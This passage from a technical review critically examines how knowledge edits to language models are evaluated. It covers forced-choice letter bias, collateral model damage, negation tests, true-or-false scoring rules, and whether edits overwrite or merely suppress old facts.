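Their sum is smallest at δ = r/2, so in this simplified case the editor makes only half of the necessary change. Unless the researchers cleared the record of earlier keys between rounds, the method itself would cause some resistance to re-editing.

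The number of edits is another possible cause. By the end of the third round, each model had received 3,000 edits, up from 1,000 after the first. Jung and colleagues found that AlphaEdit's overall performance dropped sharply after about 3,000 edits from ZsRE, even though no rounds deliberately reversed earlier edits. When they repeated past edits alongside each new one, AlphaEdit's forced-choice rate fell from 43.4% to 32.0%, even though the repeated edits agreed with the originals. A fair control for the three-round experiment would be to make 2,000 edits to other facts and then install the 1,000 new answers for the first time. If the forced-choice rates matched those of the third round, the decline would come from the number of edits and not from the conflict between them.

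## Does choosing the old answer show that the stored fact is unchanged?

Gu and colleagues conclude from their forced-choice results that many edits change what a model writes without changing its memory. Applied to the asteroid 14 Irene, the argument runs as follows:

1. When asked who discovered 14 Irene, the edited model writes "John Russell Hind".
2. When the question offers both names, the model picks "Aubert".
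3. The pick reports which answer the model's memory favours.
4. A real change to the memory would show in any format.

Therefore, the edit did not change the memory.

The experiments establish the two observations for many edits, including at least 306 of the 1,000 made with RLEdit. The other two premises are general assumptions about how language models answer questions, and both have exceptions. The experiments still support the weaker conclusion that many RLEdit and UltraEdit edits do not carry over to a question that lists both answers.

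### Bias toward a letter

A model's answer to a multiple-choice question depends partly on which letter labels each option. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested 20 models on multiple-choice exams and moved all the correct answers to the same letter. One exam was MMLU, which has four options per question and covers 57 subjects. Llama-30B's knowledge was the same in every run, but it scored 53.1% on MMLU with the answers in their usual places, 68.2% with every correct answer at A, and 41.2% with every correct answer at D.

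Such a bias could come from the letter itself or from the option's position in the list. To test which, Zheng and colleagues shuffled the letters on GPT-3.5's options, so that B might label the first option or the last. This barely reduced the imbalance between letters. When they removed the letters and had the model write out its choice, the imbalance on MMLU fell by about four fifths. GPT-3.5's bias was therefore mostly toward certain letters, although some other models still had a clear bias toward certain positions.

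Removing the letters would favor the edited answer, because the model would then have to write "John Russell Hind" or "Aubert", and the edit has directly raised the probability of writing "John Russell Hind". The test would also differ much less from free generation.

Zheng and colleagues model the probability of a letter as the product of two factors, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. One is the model's prior preference for the letter, and the other is its preference for the answer beside it. With two options, let n be the log of the model's preference for the new answer over the old one, and b the log of its preference for A over B. The log-odds of picking the new answer are then

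n − b when the new answer is option B

n + b when the new answer is option A

Suppose n = 0.5, which means that without letter bias the model would give the new answer a probability of 62%. If the bias toward A is b = 0.8, the model picks the new answer when it is at A (0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3) and the old answer when the new one is at B (0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3). Gu and colleagues' published prompt always puts the new answer at B, so the edit would count as surface compliance even though the model slightly prefers the new answer.

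Newer models of the size that editing studies use still have this bias. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with models from 1.7 billion to 1.6 trillion weights. The table shows the percentage-point difference in MMLU score between each model's best and worst letter.

| Model | Answers directly | Reasons step by step first |
|---|---|---|
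| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Li, Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have less letter bias, but the direct answers only weakly support this, since the 235-billion-weight Qwen model has almost twice the gap of the 8-billion one. Reasoning before answering reduces the bias more consistently, but the forced-choice prompt for edited models prevents such reasoning by requiring a reply of only the letter. A gap of 6.6 points is larger than UltraEdit's 3.6-point gain over the unedited baseline. This comparison is rough, because letter bias affects a model most when it has no strong preference between the answers, and such cases will not be equally common in MMLU and a set of edited facts.

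Gu and colleagues ran their order check only on the unedited model, so its result may not hold after 1,000 edits. Zheng and colleagues found no consistent pattern of letter bias even among models of the same family trained on the same data, so there is little reason to expect the bias to stay the same when editing changes the weights.

Still, letter bias would have to be very large to explain the results by itself. RLEdit's model writes the new answer for 72.5% of the questions and picks it for 41.9%. If the old answer always came first, the model would have to pick the new one an impossible 103% of the time in the reverse order for the two orders to average 72.5%. UltraEdit's model would have to pick the new answer about 80% of the time in the reverse order, compared with 37.3% in the published order. That 42-point gap is possible, but it is far larger than the shift of about two points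 in the unedited model.

When the prompt included a passage supporting the new answer, the RLEdit and UltraEdit models chose that answer about 89% of the time. This is direct evidence that they were not always choosing the same letter and could match an answer to its letter when the prompt supported it. Letter bias may have decided close cases, but it probably does not explain most of the failures.

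### Damage to the model

An edited model might also fail a forced choice because the edits damaged its ability to answer multiple-choice questions. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, shows that this damage can easily go unnoticed. Anand made 1,000 sequential CounterFact edits to two open models and measured their accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, along the way. The editors were MEMIT, AlphaEdit and LoRA, a form of finetuning that trains a small set of added weights. In three of the five pairings of model and editor, accuracy fell to about 25%, the level expected from random guessing.

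| Model | Editor | MMLU after 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None (unedited) | 62.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | LoRA, aggressive setting | 61.00% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MEMIT | 60.50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AlphaEdit | 27.50% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | MEMIT | 24.25% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | LoRA, aggressive setting | 21.25% |

Edit success stayed at 1.00 throughout, and the usual test on neighbouring subjects also looked normal. Edit success here probably means that the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the original one, since Anand calls that comparison the standard definition in the literature. A model can pass that comparison without being able to use either answer.

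Anand used the editors' published settings, except that the statistics MEMIT and AlphaEdit use to protect other knowledge came from 20,000 samples instead of 100,000, to save computation. This may have made those two editors more destructive than usual, but it cannot explain the collapse of Mistral under LoRA, which does not use these statistics.

In a forced-choice test, such a collapse could look like a memory that never changed. Jung and colleagues tested several older editors on their four-option questions, and four of them scored exactly zero after the full sequence of edits to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Zero is well below chance, so it may mean only that these models no longer gave usable replies. MEMIT's model, for example, wrote the new answer for only 1.4% of the questions in free generation and did almost as badly on unrelated ones. WISE also scored zero, but its model wrote the new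 answer for 19.3% of the questions. Those successful edits would all count as surface compliance if the zero were taken at face value.

However, general damage to the model is a poor explanation for the RLEdit and UltraEdit results. AlphaEdit steadily lowered the model's scores on general benchmarks, yet it has by far the best forced-choice score of the three editors. The models edited with RLEdit and UltraEdit also scored high when given supporting passages, which shows that they could still handle the format.

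### Damage that MMLU does not detect

An unchanged MMLU score does not guarantee that a model still chooses between answers as it did before. Anand's main experiment used facts that no edit had touched. For each question q, it compared the answer the unedited model remembered with a competing answer, after adding a passage c to the prompt:

M = log P(competing answer | q, c) − log P(remembered answer | q, c)

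Some passages agreed with the remembered answer. Others supported the competing answer with a real update, a plain false claim, or a false claim with an unsupported appeal to authority. A model that discriminates well should have a large positive M for some facts and a very negative M for others, depending on how firmly it stores each fact and how credible the passage is.

With LoRA at a gentler setting, Qwen's MMLU score after 1,000 edits was unchanged to four decimal places. Yet for the plain false claims, the spread of these log-odds across facts shrank by 36%, compared with only 2% for random weight changes of matching size. The edited model also ranked its decisions less well, so high confidence was a less reliable sign of a correct choice. When Anand gave the models documents from a search system, including misleading ones, accuracy fell from 59.2% to 47.1% for the gentle LoRA model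 and to 45.4% for MEMIT.

A model's choice between "Aubert" and "John Russell Hind" depends on what it has stored about 14 Irene and also on how it weighs competing answers in general. Sequential editing can change that weighing even for facts it never touched, so the choice may not show which answer the stored fact favours. Anand's questions all came with a passage, so the effect could be smaller in a forced choice without a passage. Only a forced-choice test on untouched facts would show how much of an editing method's low score comes from this general change.

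### Writing one answer and choosing another

Even an unedited model can give an answer in one format and reject it in another, so a real change to a stored fact need not show in every format. Researchers call a model generator-validator consistent if it endorses the answers it writes. In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" when asked for 7 + 8 and then called "7+8=15" false (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023, *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*).

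One of their tests closely resembles the forced choice. They had a model write a correct answer and a misleading one to a trivia question. They then showed it the question with the two answers in random order and asked which was right. The model was consistent if it chose the answer it had presented as correct. GPT-4 was consistent on 95.3% of the questions, GPT-3.5 on 89.6%, and Alpaca-30B, a weaker open model, on 79.9%. Across the study's six kinds of task, Alpaca-30B averaged only 59.9%, not far above the 50% that random choices would give.

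A small model can be much less consistent. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared how probable a model made each answer with how strongly it replied "Yes" when asked if that answer was correct. For Gemma-2-2B, which has two billion weights, the correlation between these two measures was only 0.19 on correct answers to trivia questions. The model endorsed 63.7% of these correct answers. In another example, its most likely completion of a sentence about what kind of thing olives are was "fruit", but it replied "No" when asked whether olives are fruit.

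Some surface compliance is unsurprising given these figures, but the rates after editing look higher. At least 42% of the RLEdit edits that pass exact match fail the forced choice, compared with 20.1% of trivia questions for Alpaca-30B. The trivia test was also probably easier to pass, because its misleading answer was one the model had just made up to be wrong. The edited model used to give "Aubert" as its real answer, so "Aubert" should be harder to reject.

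The most relevant baseline in the experiment by Gu and colleagues is the unedited Llama model. The researchers kept only questions on which this model had given the old answer twice, yet it picked the new answer for 33.7% of them. If a pick shows which answer is stronger in the model's memory, then about a third of the supposed firm beliefs were not beliefs even before the first edit. If they were beliefs, then a model can pick an answer that contradicts what it believes. Either way, the argument from surface compliance is somewhat weaker.

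Part of this mismatch may come from the wording of the prompts rather than the list of options, but that would still be evidence against the idea that stored facts show up in every format.

Knowledge from ordinary training often fails to carry over to new formats. In *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 16 unedited models on 4,411 factual and mathematical questions, then varied the wording, format, context or language without changing the correct answer. Some initially correct answers changed. For example, one model correctly placed the municipality of Acolman in Mexico but placed it in Pakistan when the context changed.

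Shi and colleagues also measured how much a model's hidden state just before the answer changed between versions of a question. Among the questions that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had answered correctly in their original form, its accuracy on the new versions was 83.8% for facts with stable hidden states and 66.3% for facts with unstable ones. The model lost about a sixth of its correct answers in the first group and a third in the second without being edited, so edited facts should not be required to be more consistent than unedited ones.

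### Why the two can come apart

A model's probability of writing an answer depends on how common the answer is as well as on whether the model treats it as correct. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* with "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction". Both are correct names for a sudden blockage of blood flow to the heart, but a model is much more likely to write "heart attack".

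They correct for this by comparing two prompts, one that asks for a correct answer and one that asks for an incorrect answer. If P₊(y) and P₋(y) are the probabilities that the model writes answer y in response to each, the corrected score is

log P₊(y) − log P₋(y)

They derive this score for an idealized agent that never writes an answer it believes is wrong when asked for a right one, and never writes one it believes is right when asked for a wrong one. Under a further assumption about how often the agent uses each phrase, the score equals the log-odds that it endorses y. Real language models meet these conditions only approximately.

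The formula suggests how surface compliance could arise after editing. Suppose an edit makes "John Russell Hind" likely after any prompt that mentions 14 Irene. The model then gives the name with a probability of 0.9 both when asked who discovered the asteroid and when asked for someone who did *not* discover it. The two terms cancel, so the score is 0. By this measure, the edit has made the name more likely in that context without making it a better answer, so the model would be no more likely to pick it from a list.

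Experimenters could test this by asking edited models for wrong answers. If the model edited with RLEdit wrote "John Russell Hind" in both cases and the one edited with AlphaEdit did not, that would support Gu and colleagues' conclusion more directly than the forced choice does.

### An edit that works for one kind of question

An edit can make a real change that affects only some kinds of question. Making "John" likely after "14 Irene" does not by itself enable the model to compare two names and reply with a letter. But the edit has changed something, because someone who asks the plain question will get the right answer.

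Huang and colleagues found that a model's accuracy depends on the form of the question, both before and after editing. Before editing, the models they tested got every fact wrong when asked directly, but answered some multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions about the same facts correctly. Editing did little to improve the scores on those questions, and sometimes lowered them. Across all question types, the only method that helped more than slightly put the new fact in the prompt without changing the weights.

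The strongest reply to this objection is that the model edited with AlphaEdit picks the new answer for 79.4% of the questions in the same test, with the same facts, prompt and original model. The format therefore does not prevent an edit from succeeding. When the model compares two names, it can use whatever AlphaEdit changes but mostly cannot use what RLEdit and UltraEdit change.

AlphaEdit also succeeds in part with false facts. In the four-option test of Jung and colleagues, Llama picked the new answer for 43.4% of the questions with AlphaEdit and 1.0% with GRACE. The unedited baseline is missing, but GRACE can again serve as a rough substitute. If the unedited rate was similar to the rate with GRACE, AlphaEdit raised it by about 42 points.

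The reply shows that failure on this test is evidence about the editor, but not that a failed edit left the stored fact unchanged, because an edit can change a fact partially. The results support the claim that RLEdit and UltraEdit edits often affect the answer to the plain question but not the forced choice.

### Picking the new answer for the wrong reason

A forced choice can also overstate how much an edit has changed. The model may pick "John Russell Hind" because the edit has made that name more probable wherever it appears. Zhang and colleagues tested for a similar effect by putting the edited statement before an unrelated question, as in "Microsoft was founded by Steve Jobs. Who is the founder of Amazon?" The average probability of the misplaced answer, here "Steve Jobs", was 4.6% in the unedited GPT-J, 26.1% after ROME edits and 77.4% after ordinary finetuning. The correct answer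 was more probable than the misplaced one in 64.8% of cases before editing, 32.6% after ROME and 4.6% after finetuning.

A forced-choice question also includes the new answer shortly before the model replies. The effect may be weaker there because the model has to produce a letter rather than the name. But other results also suggest this effect. For example, Liu and colleagues found in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* that edited models often give the new answer even when a negated question makes it wrong.

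A simple control is a question about the same subject for which the new answer is incorrect. For 14 Irene, one could ask who owned the observatory where its discoverer worked, and offer "John Russell Hind" and "George Bishop" as answers. Hind worked at Bishop's observatory in London, so the correct answer is Bishop. A model that picks Hind both here and when asked who discovered 14 Irene associates the name with the asteroid but hasn't learned how they are related.

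The model may also pick the new answer because the edit has weakened the old one. Suppose the model's scores before the edit are 6 for "Aubert", 2 for "John Russell Hind" and 2 for "Karl Ludwig Harding", the false alternative in the dataset. An edit that lowers "Aubert" to 0 and changes nothing else makes the model pick Hind over Aubert. But the model has learned nothing about Hind, and it would pick Harding over Aubert by the same margin.

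*One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) argues that ROME and MEMIT may work largely by suppressing old facts, since reversing a small part of the edited model's computation can bring them back. The paper suggests that the same limit may apply to other locate-then-edit methods, which include AlphaEdit. Some of the picks in AlphaEdit's 79.4% could therefore reflect a weaker "Aubert" more than a stronger "John Russell Hind". The test offers only two options, so it cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

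### A better forced-choice test

A more informative test would add a third option, a wrong answer that the model has never favoured, such as Harding for 14 Irene. *CaseEdit* offers the old answer, the new answer and three unrelated ones, and assigns the letters A to E at random.

Assigning letters to the options at random removes letter bias from an average over many questions, but each question still appears in only one order. To classify individual edits, researchers need to ask each question several times. Zheng and colleagues rotate the options so that every answer appears once beside every letter, then average the probabilities. For three options, this takes three runs per question, compared with six for all possible orders. They also describe a method that needs less computation, which estimates the letter bias from about 5% of the questions and corrects the rest. For edited models,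 researchers would have to repeat that estimate after each round of editing.

The table shows how one might interpret the results for the 14 Irene edit.

| Result over all orders | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Picks Hind each time, and Bishop in the observatory question | The edit carries over to this format |
| Picks Hind each time, and also in the observatory question | The edit tied the name to the asteroid |
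| Gives Hind and Harding similar probabilities, and Aubert a low one | The edit suppressed the old answer |
| Picks Aubert each time | The old answer still wins in this format |
| Picks the same letter each time | Letter bias decides the choice |

Researchers should run the same test on unedited facts. They would record what the model writes for each question, offer that answer alongside two others, and count how often the model picks one of the others. If this happened for 20% of unedited facts and 42% of the edits that pass exact match, then 22 of those 42 points would be specific to the edits. The unedited facts should be about as familiar to the model as the edited ones, since a model will switch from a guess like "Aubert" more easily than from a fact it has seen thousands of times.

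This comparison could follow Anand's design, in which the untouched facts share no subject with the edited ones but match them in relation and answer length. Anand also kept only the facts that the unedited model recalled correctly and confidently under three different prompts, which left 174 of 500. This filter is much stricter than Gu and colleagues' check for firm beliefs. Running the test on untouched facts before and after editing would also show whether the edits had changed how the model chooses in general.

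The last requirement is to test the model's abilities at every stage of editing, not only at the end. A general exam such as MMLU would have exposed the three collapsed models in Anand's study. To check the forced choice specifically, researchers can add a passage that states the new answer and see whether the model then picks it. If it still can't, its other picks are not evidence of what it has stored.

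## Negated and true-or-false questions about an edited fact

A model that has learned that John Russell Hind discovered the asteroid 14 Irene should name him when asked who discovered it, should not name him when asked who did *not* discover it, and should accept the statement that he discovered it. Liu and colleagues tested edited models on negated and true-or-false questions in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* and concluded that editing works largely through shortcuts. The edited models did badly on negation, but so do unedited models, and the paper gives no unedited baseline.

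The experiments covered nine editors, all from the locate-then-edit family, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit. They did not include RLEdit or UltraEdit, the editors with small gains in the forced-choice test. The datasets were CounterFact, ZsRE, MQuAKE and Wiki-Counterfact, another collection of false facts. For each one, the researchers made 2,000 edits in batches of 100 to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They also gave the other editors AlphaEdit's protection for earlier edits.

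### Adding "not" to the prompt

In the paper's main example, an edit changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The researchers wrote plain and negated versions of both the edit and the test, which gives four combinations.

| Code | Statement used for the edit | End of the test prompt | Should the model write "English"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PP | Her mother language is English | "is" | yes |
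| PN | Her mother language is English | "is not" | no |
| NN | Her mother language is not English | "is not" | yes |
| NP | Her mother language is not English | "is" | no |

Each combination's score is the share of cases in which the model's output matches the new answer token for token. A good editor would score high on PP and NN, where the edit and the test match, and low on PN and NP, where they are opposites. Rectified efficacy is the score on a matching pair minus the score on an opposite pair. There are four such differences, and their average simplifies to

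rectified efficacy = (PP + NN)/2 − (PN + NP)/2

A perfect editor would score 100. An editor that makes the model write "English" after every prompt would score 0, but so would one whose edits never work, so readers also need the plain score to tell these two apart. The table shows AlphaEdit's results on Llama.

| Dataset | PP | PN | NN | NP | Rectified efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 95.6% | 73.1% | 96.0% | 83.0% | 17.8 |
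| ZsRE | 94.2% | 87.5% | 93.6% | 86.8% | 6.8 |
| MQuAKE | 91.4% | 53.4% | 89.8% | 73.2% | 27.3 |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 65.4% | 4.2% | 64.2% | 36.2% | 44.6 |

On ZsRE, adding "not" to the test prompt lowers the rate at which the model writes the new answer by less than 7 points. With the other eight editors, the model also writes the new answer on 83.0% to 88.6% of these negated tests. AlphaEdit largely passed the forced-choice test on ZsRE questions, so an edit can work when the model chooses between two names and still fail when the prompt is negated.

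The NP column shows that after an edit with a negated statement, such as "is not English", the model completed the plain prompt with the denied answer ("English") in 83.0% of CounterFact cases. Unedited Llama models almost never give CounterFact's false answers, so these edits installed the claims they were worded to deny.

The Wiki-Counterfact results do not fit the paper's statement that all nine editors "collapse entirely" on all four datasets. Depending on the editor, the edited Llama gives the new answer after 65.1% to 78.3% of the plain prompts but only 4.2% to 8.2% of the negated ones. The paper's text describes the scores on opposite pairs as usually higher for this dataset, but its table shows they are the lowest of the four. The paper does not explain the difference.

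These low scores don't prove that the model understood "not", because it may have failed to write the new answer for some other reason. An appendix reports that for AlphaEdit on Wiki-Counterfact, the new answer is still more probable than the old one after 78.2% of the negated prompts. That figure is hard to interpret without a baseline, because an unedited model that knows Darrieux's mother tongue is French should also rank "English" above "French" after "is not", since her mother tongue is not English.

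Some of the published averages are also wrong. The paper gives a rectified efficacy of −1.6 for AlphaEdit on Qwen and ZsRE, but the four differences average about +1.8. It gives 9.4 for PMET on Llama and ZsRE, but the differences average 6.3.

### The shortcut explanation

Liu and colleagues trace the failures to the locate-then-edit objective, which they suspect ties "Darrieux" directly to "English" while the words in between have little influence. They compare editing to an adversarial attack, in which a tiny change to a photo of a panda makes an image classifier label it a gibbon. Both methods search for a small change that produces a chosen output, without requiring that output to follow from the meaning of the input.

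Part of this follows from how language models read. They process text from left to right, so the hidden state at "Darrieux" is identical whether the next words are "is" or "is not". An edit at that token retrieves the same value in both prompts, and only the computation at later tokens can take the "not" into account. But this is equally true of facts learned in ordinary training. (In a question such as "Who did not discover 14 Irene?", the negation comes before the subject and can affect its hidden state.)

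Tests without negation give more direct evidence of a link between the subject and the new answer. Zhang and colleagues found such a link with their Microsoft questions after ROME edits, and their MEMIT figures are similar. On questions about the same subject but a different relation, the average probability of the edit's new answer rose from 0.63% in the unedited GPT-J to 33.45%. On questions about a different subject but the same relation, it reached only 0.95%.

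Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in newer models edited with MEMIT. The new answer beat the correct one on most questions of the first kind, but on only 18% to 21% of those about a different subject. They point out that the training prompt fits two rules perfectly. The model could change this particular fact about the subject, or it could give the new answer whenever the subject appears. Success on that prompt therefore cannot show which rule the model has learned. However, they found that edited chat models often use the new fact fluently in ordinary conversation, so an edit probably creates more than a link between the subject and the new answer.

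### How unedited models handle "not"

Attributing the negation failures to editing requires knowing how often the same models ignore "not" before any edits. Liu and colleagues argue in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* that tests of specificity should compare an edited model with its own behavior before the edit, but their negation experiments don't include this comparison.

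Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, measured something close to it. They asked eight unedited models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and then negated versions of them. When a model had answered the original question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated version 37% to 71% of the time, depending on the model. Even Claude Sonnet 5 did so about 40% of the time.

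Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, which is closely related to the model in the editing experiments, had the highest rate. Its rate was even higher, at 86.5%, when it completed sentences from RippleEdits, a benchmark for knowledge editing, such as "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not".

On CounterFact, whose prompts are also sentences to complete, AlphaEdit's model wrote the new answer after 95.6% of plain prompts and 73.1% of negated ones. It therefore repeated the new answer after negation for at most 73.1/95.6 = 76% of its successful edits. None of the nine editors exceeds 80% by this calculation. So on these prompts, the edited Llama repeated its answer despite "not" no more often than an unedited Llama does with facts from its original training.

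An unedited model's weakness also limits the rectified efficacy that an editor can achieve. If a model repeats a share r of its known answers after "not", and treats edited facts like any others, then PN = r × PP and

PP − PN = (1 − r) × PP

With r = 0.865 and a plain score of 95.6%, the expected difference is about 13 points. AlphaEdit's actual difference on CounterFact is 22.5 points, which is better than expected by this standard, even though it looks like a failure.

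On ZsRE, editing does seem to make the model more likely to repeat its answer when the question is negated. ZsRE prompts are questions, and the nearest match in the study by Yoon and colleagues is PopQA, a set of factual questions on which Llama repeated 56.7% of its correct answers. AlphaEdit's scores of 94.2% and 87.5% imply that the edited model repeated at least (94.2 + 87.5 − 100)/94.2 = 86.7% of its successful edits, 30 percentage points more. Both comparisons are rough because the two studies used different versions of Llama. Yoon and colleagues also averaged over four forms of negation and used an LLM judge to decide whether answers matched, whereas the editing experiments required an exact match.

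The strength of the edits may explain the excess. Yoon and colleagues found that models repeat an answer more often when they are more confident in it. In Gemma 3-12B, the model they studied most closely, negation works partly by making certain attention heads read less from tokens such as "Spain", from which the model retrieves the original answer. If that answer has strong enough support, the model still gives it. Editing methods directly raise the probability of the new answer, so negation may be less able to suppress an edited fact than an ordinary one. A fair baseline would therefore use unedited facts that the model recalls with similar confidence.

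Evidence also suggests that unedited models contain a shortcut around negation. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, gave six open models prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and checked which of two answers scored higher. The models were right on 92% to 97% of the plain prompts and 45% to 58% of the negated ones, compared with 50% for random choices.

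Yet adding "not" moved the scores in the right direction in at least 95% of the pairs, though often too little to change which answer scored highest. When Zhou and colleagues kept attention in the later layers from bringing in information from earlier words, Llama 3.1's accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5% to 67.8%. They conclude that this attention promotes words associated with the prompt and overrides a part of the model that processes negation.

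Experimenters could make the test of edits more informative by using the same measure to check whether adding "not" lowers the score of "English" relative to other languages, even when "English" still comes first. If adding "not" barely changed the relative score for edited facts but clearly changed it for unedited ones, that would support the shortcut explanation much better than the present results do.

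Another approach would be to edit a model that already handles negation well. Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3-12B to reject its original answer more firmly the more confident it had been in that answer. On PopQA, the share of answers that changed under negation rose from 58.1% to 96.6%, with little loss of general ability. If this model still gave the new answer after "not" once it was edited, the main cause would be the editing method.

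Editing negated facts into a model does not seem to fix its trouble with negation. *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) reports trying this with AlphaEdit, using 1,000 negated statements. Performance improved slightly on negated text but fell on some of the original text, and the paper concludes that the underlying problem remained.

### Judging a statement true or false

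In the second experiment by Liu and colleagues, the question contains the new answer. The prompt tells the model to act as a strict fact-checker, rely only on its own knowledge and reply with one word, "True" or "False". It then presents a statement such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English." After a successful edit, the correct reply is "True". An edit that only makes the model more likely to write "English" would not directly help it give that reply.

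The first figure in each table cell is the share of plain prompts to which the model responds with the new answer, and the second is the model's accuracy on the true-or-false test.

| Dataset | Qwen, MEMIT | Qwen, AlphaEdit | Llama, MEMIT | Llama, AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 93.4% / 37.3% | 86.0% / 31.2% | 98.2% / 64.6% | 95.6% / 76.5% |
| ZsRE | 96.5% / 48.8% | 82.4% / 47.3% | 95.4% / 64.4% | 94.2% / 70.9% |
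| Wiki-Counterfact | 58.0% / 13.6% | 42.0% / 16.8% | 77.5% / 60.9% | 65.4% / 65.8% |
| MQuAKE | 69.9% / 14.9% | 14.2% / 16.8% | 96.7% / 32.8% | 91.4% / 33.5% |

With MEMIT on Qwen, the model writes the new answer for 96.5% of the ZsRE edits, but its accuracy on the true-or-false statements is only 48.8%. On CounterFact, the figures are 93.4% and 37.3%. The paper's main text gives only the Qwen results. The Llama results are in an appendix, and the gaps there are mostly much smaller. With Llama, AlphaEdit has no gap on Wiki-Counterfact and the highest true-or-false accuracy of the nine editors on three of the four datasets, in line with its good forced-choice result.

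Two figures for Qwen on MQuAKE look like errors. The first is AlphaEdit's 14.2% for writing the new answer, when the other editors score between 38.2% and 72.4%. The same figure should appear in the MQuAKE part of the Qwen negation table, but AlphaEdit is missing there, so there is nothing to check it against. The second is the 74.1% true-or-false accuracy of EMMET, an editor related to MEMIT. The other editors score between 11.9% and 16.8%, and the model edited with EMMET writes the new answer in only 38.2% of cases. The 74.1% could be a misprint, or the edits may have damaged the model so that it replies "True" to almost anything.

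Comparing the 48.8% score to a coin toss is misleading because of the scoring rule. The researchers left out statements to which the model had not replied "True" or "False" before the edit, and those to which it replied "True" both before and after. An unedited model would therefore score 0%, because the only statements left would be those it answered "False", and each of those counts as a failure.

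Suppose a model accepts 40 of 100 statements before editing. After editing, it accepts 36 of those 40 and 30 of the 60 it used to reject. It now accepts 66 of the 100 statements, but its reported accuracy is 30/64 = 47%, because the score excludes the 36 statements it accepted both times. If it answered at random after the edit, about 20 statements would be excluded, and the expected accuracy would be 30/80 = 37.5%. Chance accuracy is 50% only if the model accepted none of the statements before the edit. The paper does not report how many statements it excluded, so the chance level for each dataset is unknown.

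Because the baseline is zero, AlphaEdit's 76.5% on CounterFact with Llama means that the model changed its reply from "False" to "True" for about three quarters of the statements counted in the score. If these changes are specific to the edited facts, most of the edits affected more than the model's tendency to write a particular word.

The scores must also depend on how well the original model judges statements. MEMIT's accuracy on Wiki-Counterfact is 60.9% with Llama and 13.6% with Qwen, a much wider gap than between their plain scores. Qwen may be more inclined to reply "False" when told to be strict. The *RankAlign* experiments showed that unedited models don't always endorse correct answers either. The missing baseline is how often the unedited Llama and Qwen models accept true statements whose answers they can already write.

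The edited model should accept every statement in the test, so a general shift toward answering "True" would look like success. Adding two statements per edit would reveal such a shift. After the Darrieux edit, the model should reject "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is French", which it used to accept, and should still reject the same sentence with "German". If it accepts both of these as well as the edited statement, it has become more likely to answer "True", regardless of what it has stored about Darrieux.

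## When the old answer comes back

After the edit to Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue, a model completes the plain prompt with "English", but it may return to "French" when other text comes first. Several research groups interpret such returns as evidence that editing methods suppress old facts without erasing them. There is strong evidence that old answers can return with locate-then-edit methods. It is less clear what this reveals about how the model stores facts, because one technique that brings old answers back also helps unedited models give answers they would otherwise miss.

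### Overwriting and suppression

An edit overwrites a fact if the model no longer contains the information needed to produce the old answer. It suppresses the fact if that information remains but no longer determines the model's answer to an ordinary question.

ROME's arithmetic shows why these are hard to tell apart. The edited matrix is the old one plus a change, Ŵ = W + Δ, so for any key k the layer's output is

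Ŵk = Wk + Δk

For the subject's own key, this sum equals the new value, which completely replaces the old one at that layer. But the other layers are unchanged and may still support the old answer. Text before the subject can also change the key, in which case Δk may no longer cancel the old value.

Subtracting a saved copy of Δ from the edited model would restore the original, but it wouldn't show whether the edited model still held the old answer. An informative test has to recover that answer without supplying it. The test also needs a comparison with facts the model never learned, because a trained recovery method may add knowledge itself. In *Forgotten but Recognizable* (2026), a study of image models, a newly trained classifier recognized "forgotten" objects even from the internal features of a model retrained without those objects.

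Research on unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a model, offers two possible criteria for judging whether the knowledge is still there. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) finetunes the model on paragraphs about a topic that leave out the answers to the test questions, and counts the knowledge as suppressed if accuracy returns. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, Dingeto (2026) calls knowledge concealed if a prompt, password or trigger can bring it back without a weight change, and erased if none can.

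Dingeto also includes a baseline of questions that the model can't answer. A method that uses a model's hidden states to identify which option it recognizes found 70% to 87% of the answers when models had been instructed to hide them, but only 28% to 40% when models couldn't answer the questions. After unlearning, the method did no better than on this baseline. Studies of edits seldom include such a baseline.

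### Superficial editing

*Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) calls an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to a plain prompt but returns to the old one when the prompt includes certain added text. In the paper's example, an edit replaces Joe Biden with Donald Trump as president of the United States. Llama-3-8B-Instruct then completes "The President of the United States is" with Trump, but goes back to Biden if the prompt first asks whether Biden is the president.

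The tests used three kinds of added text: a Wikipedia summary about the old answer, the old answer repeated several times, and a yes-or-no question that names it. The table shows how often the edited Llama returned to the old answer on CounterFact prompts. Every editor passed the standard probability comparison on at least 94.9% of the prompts without added text.

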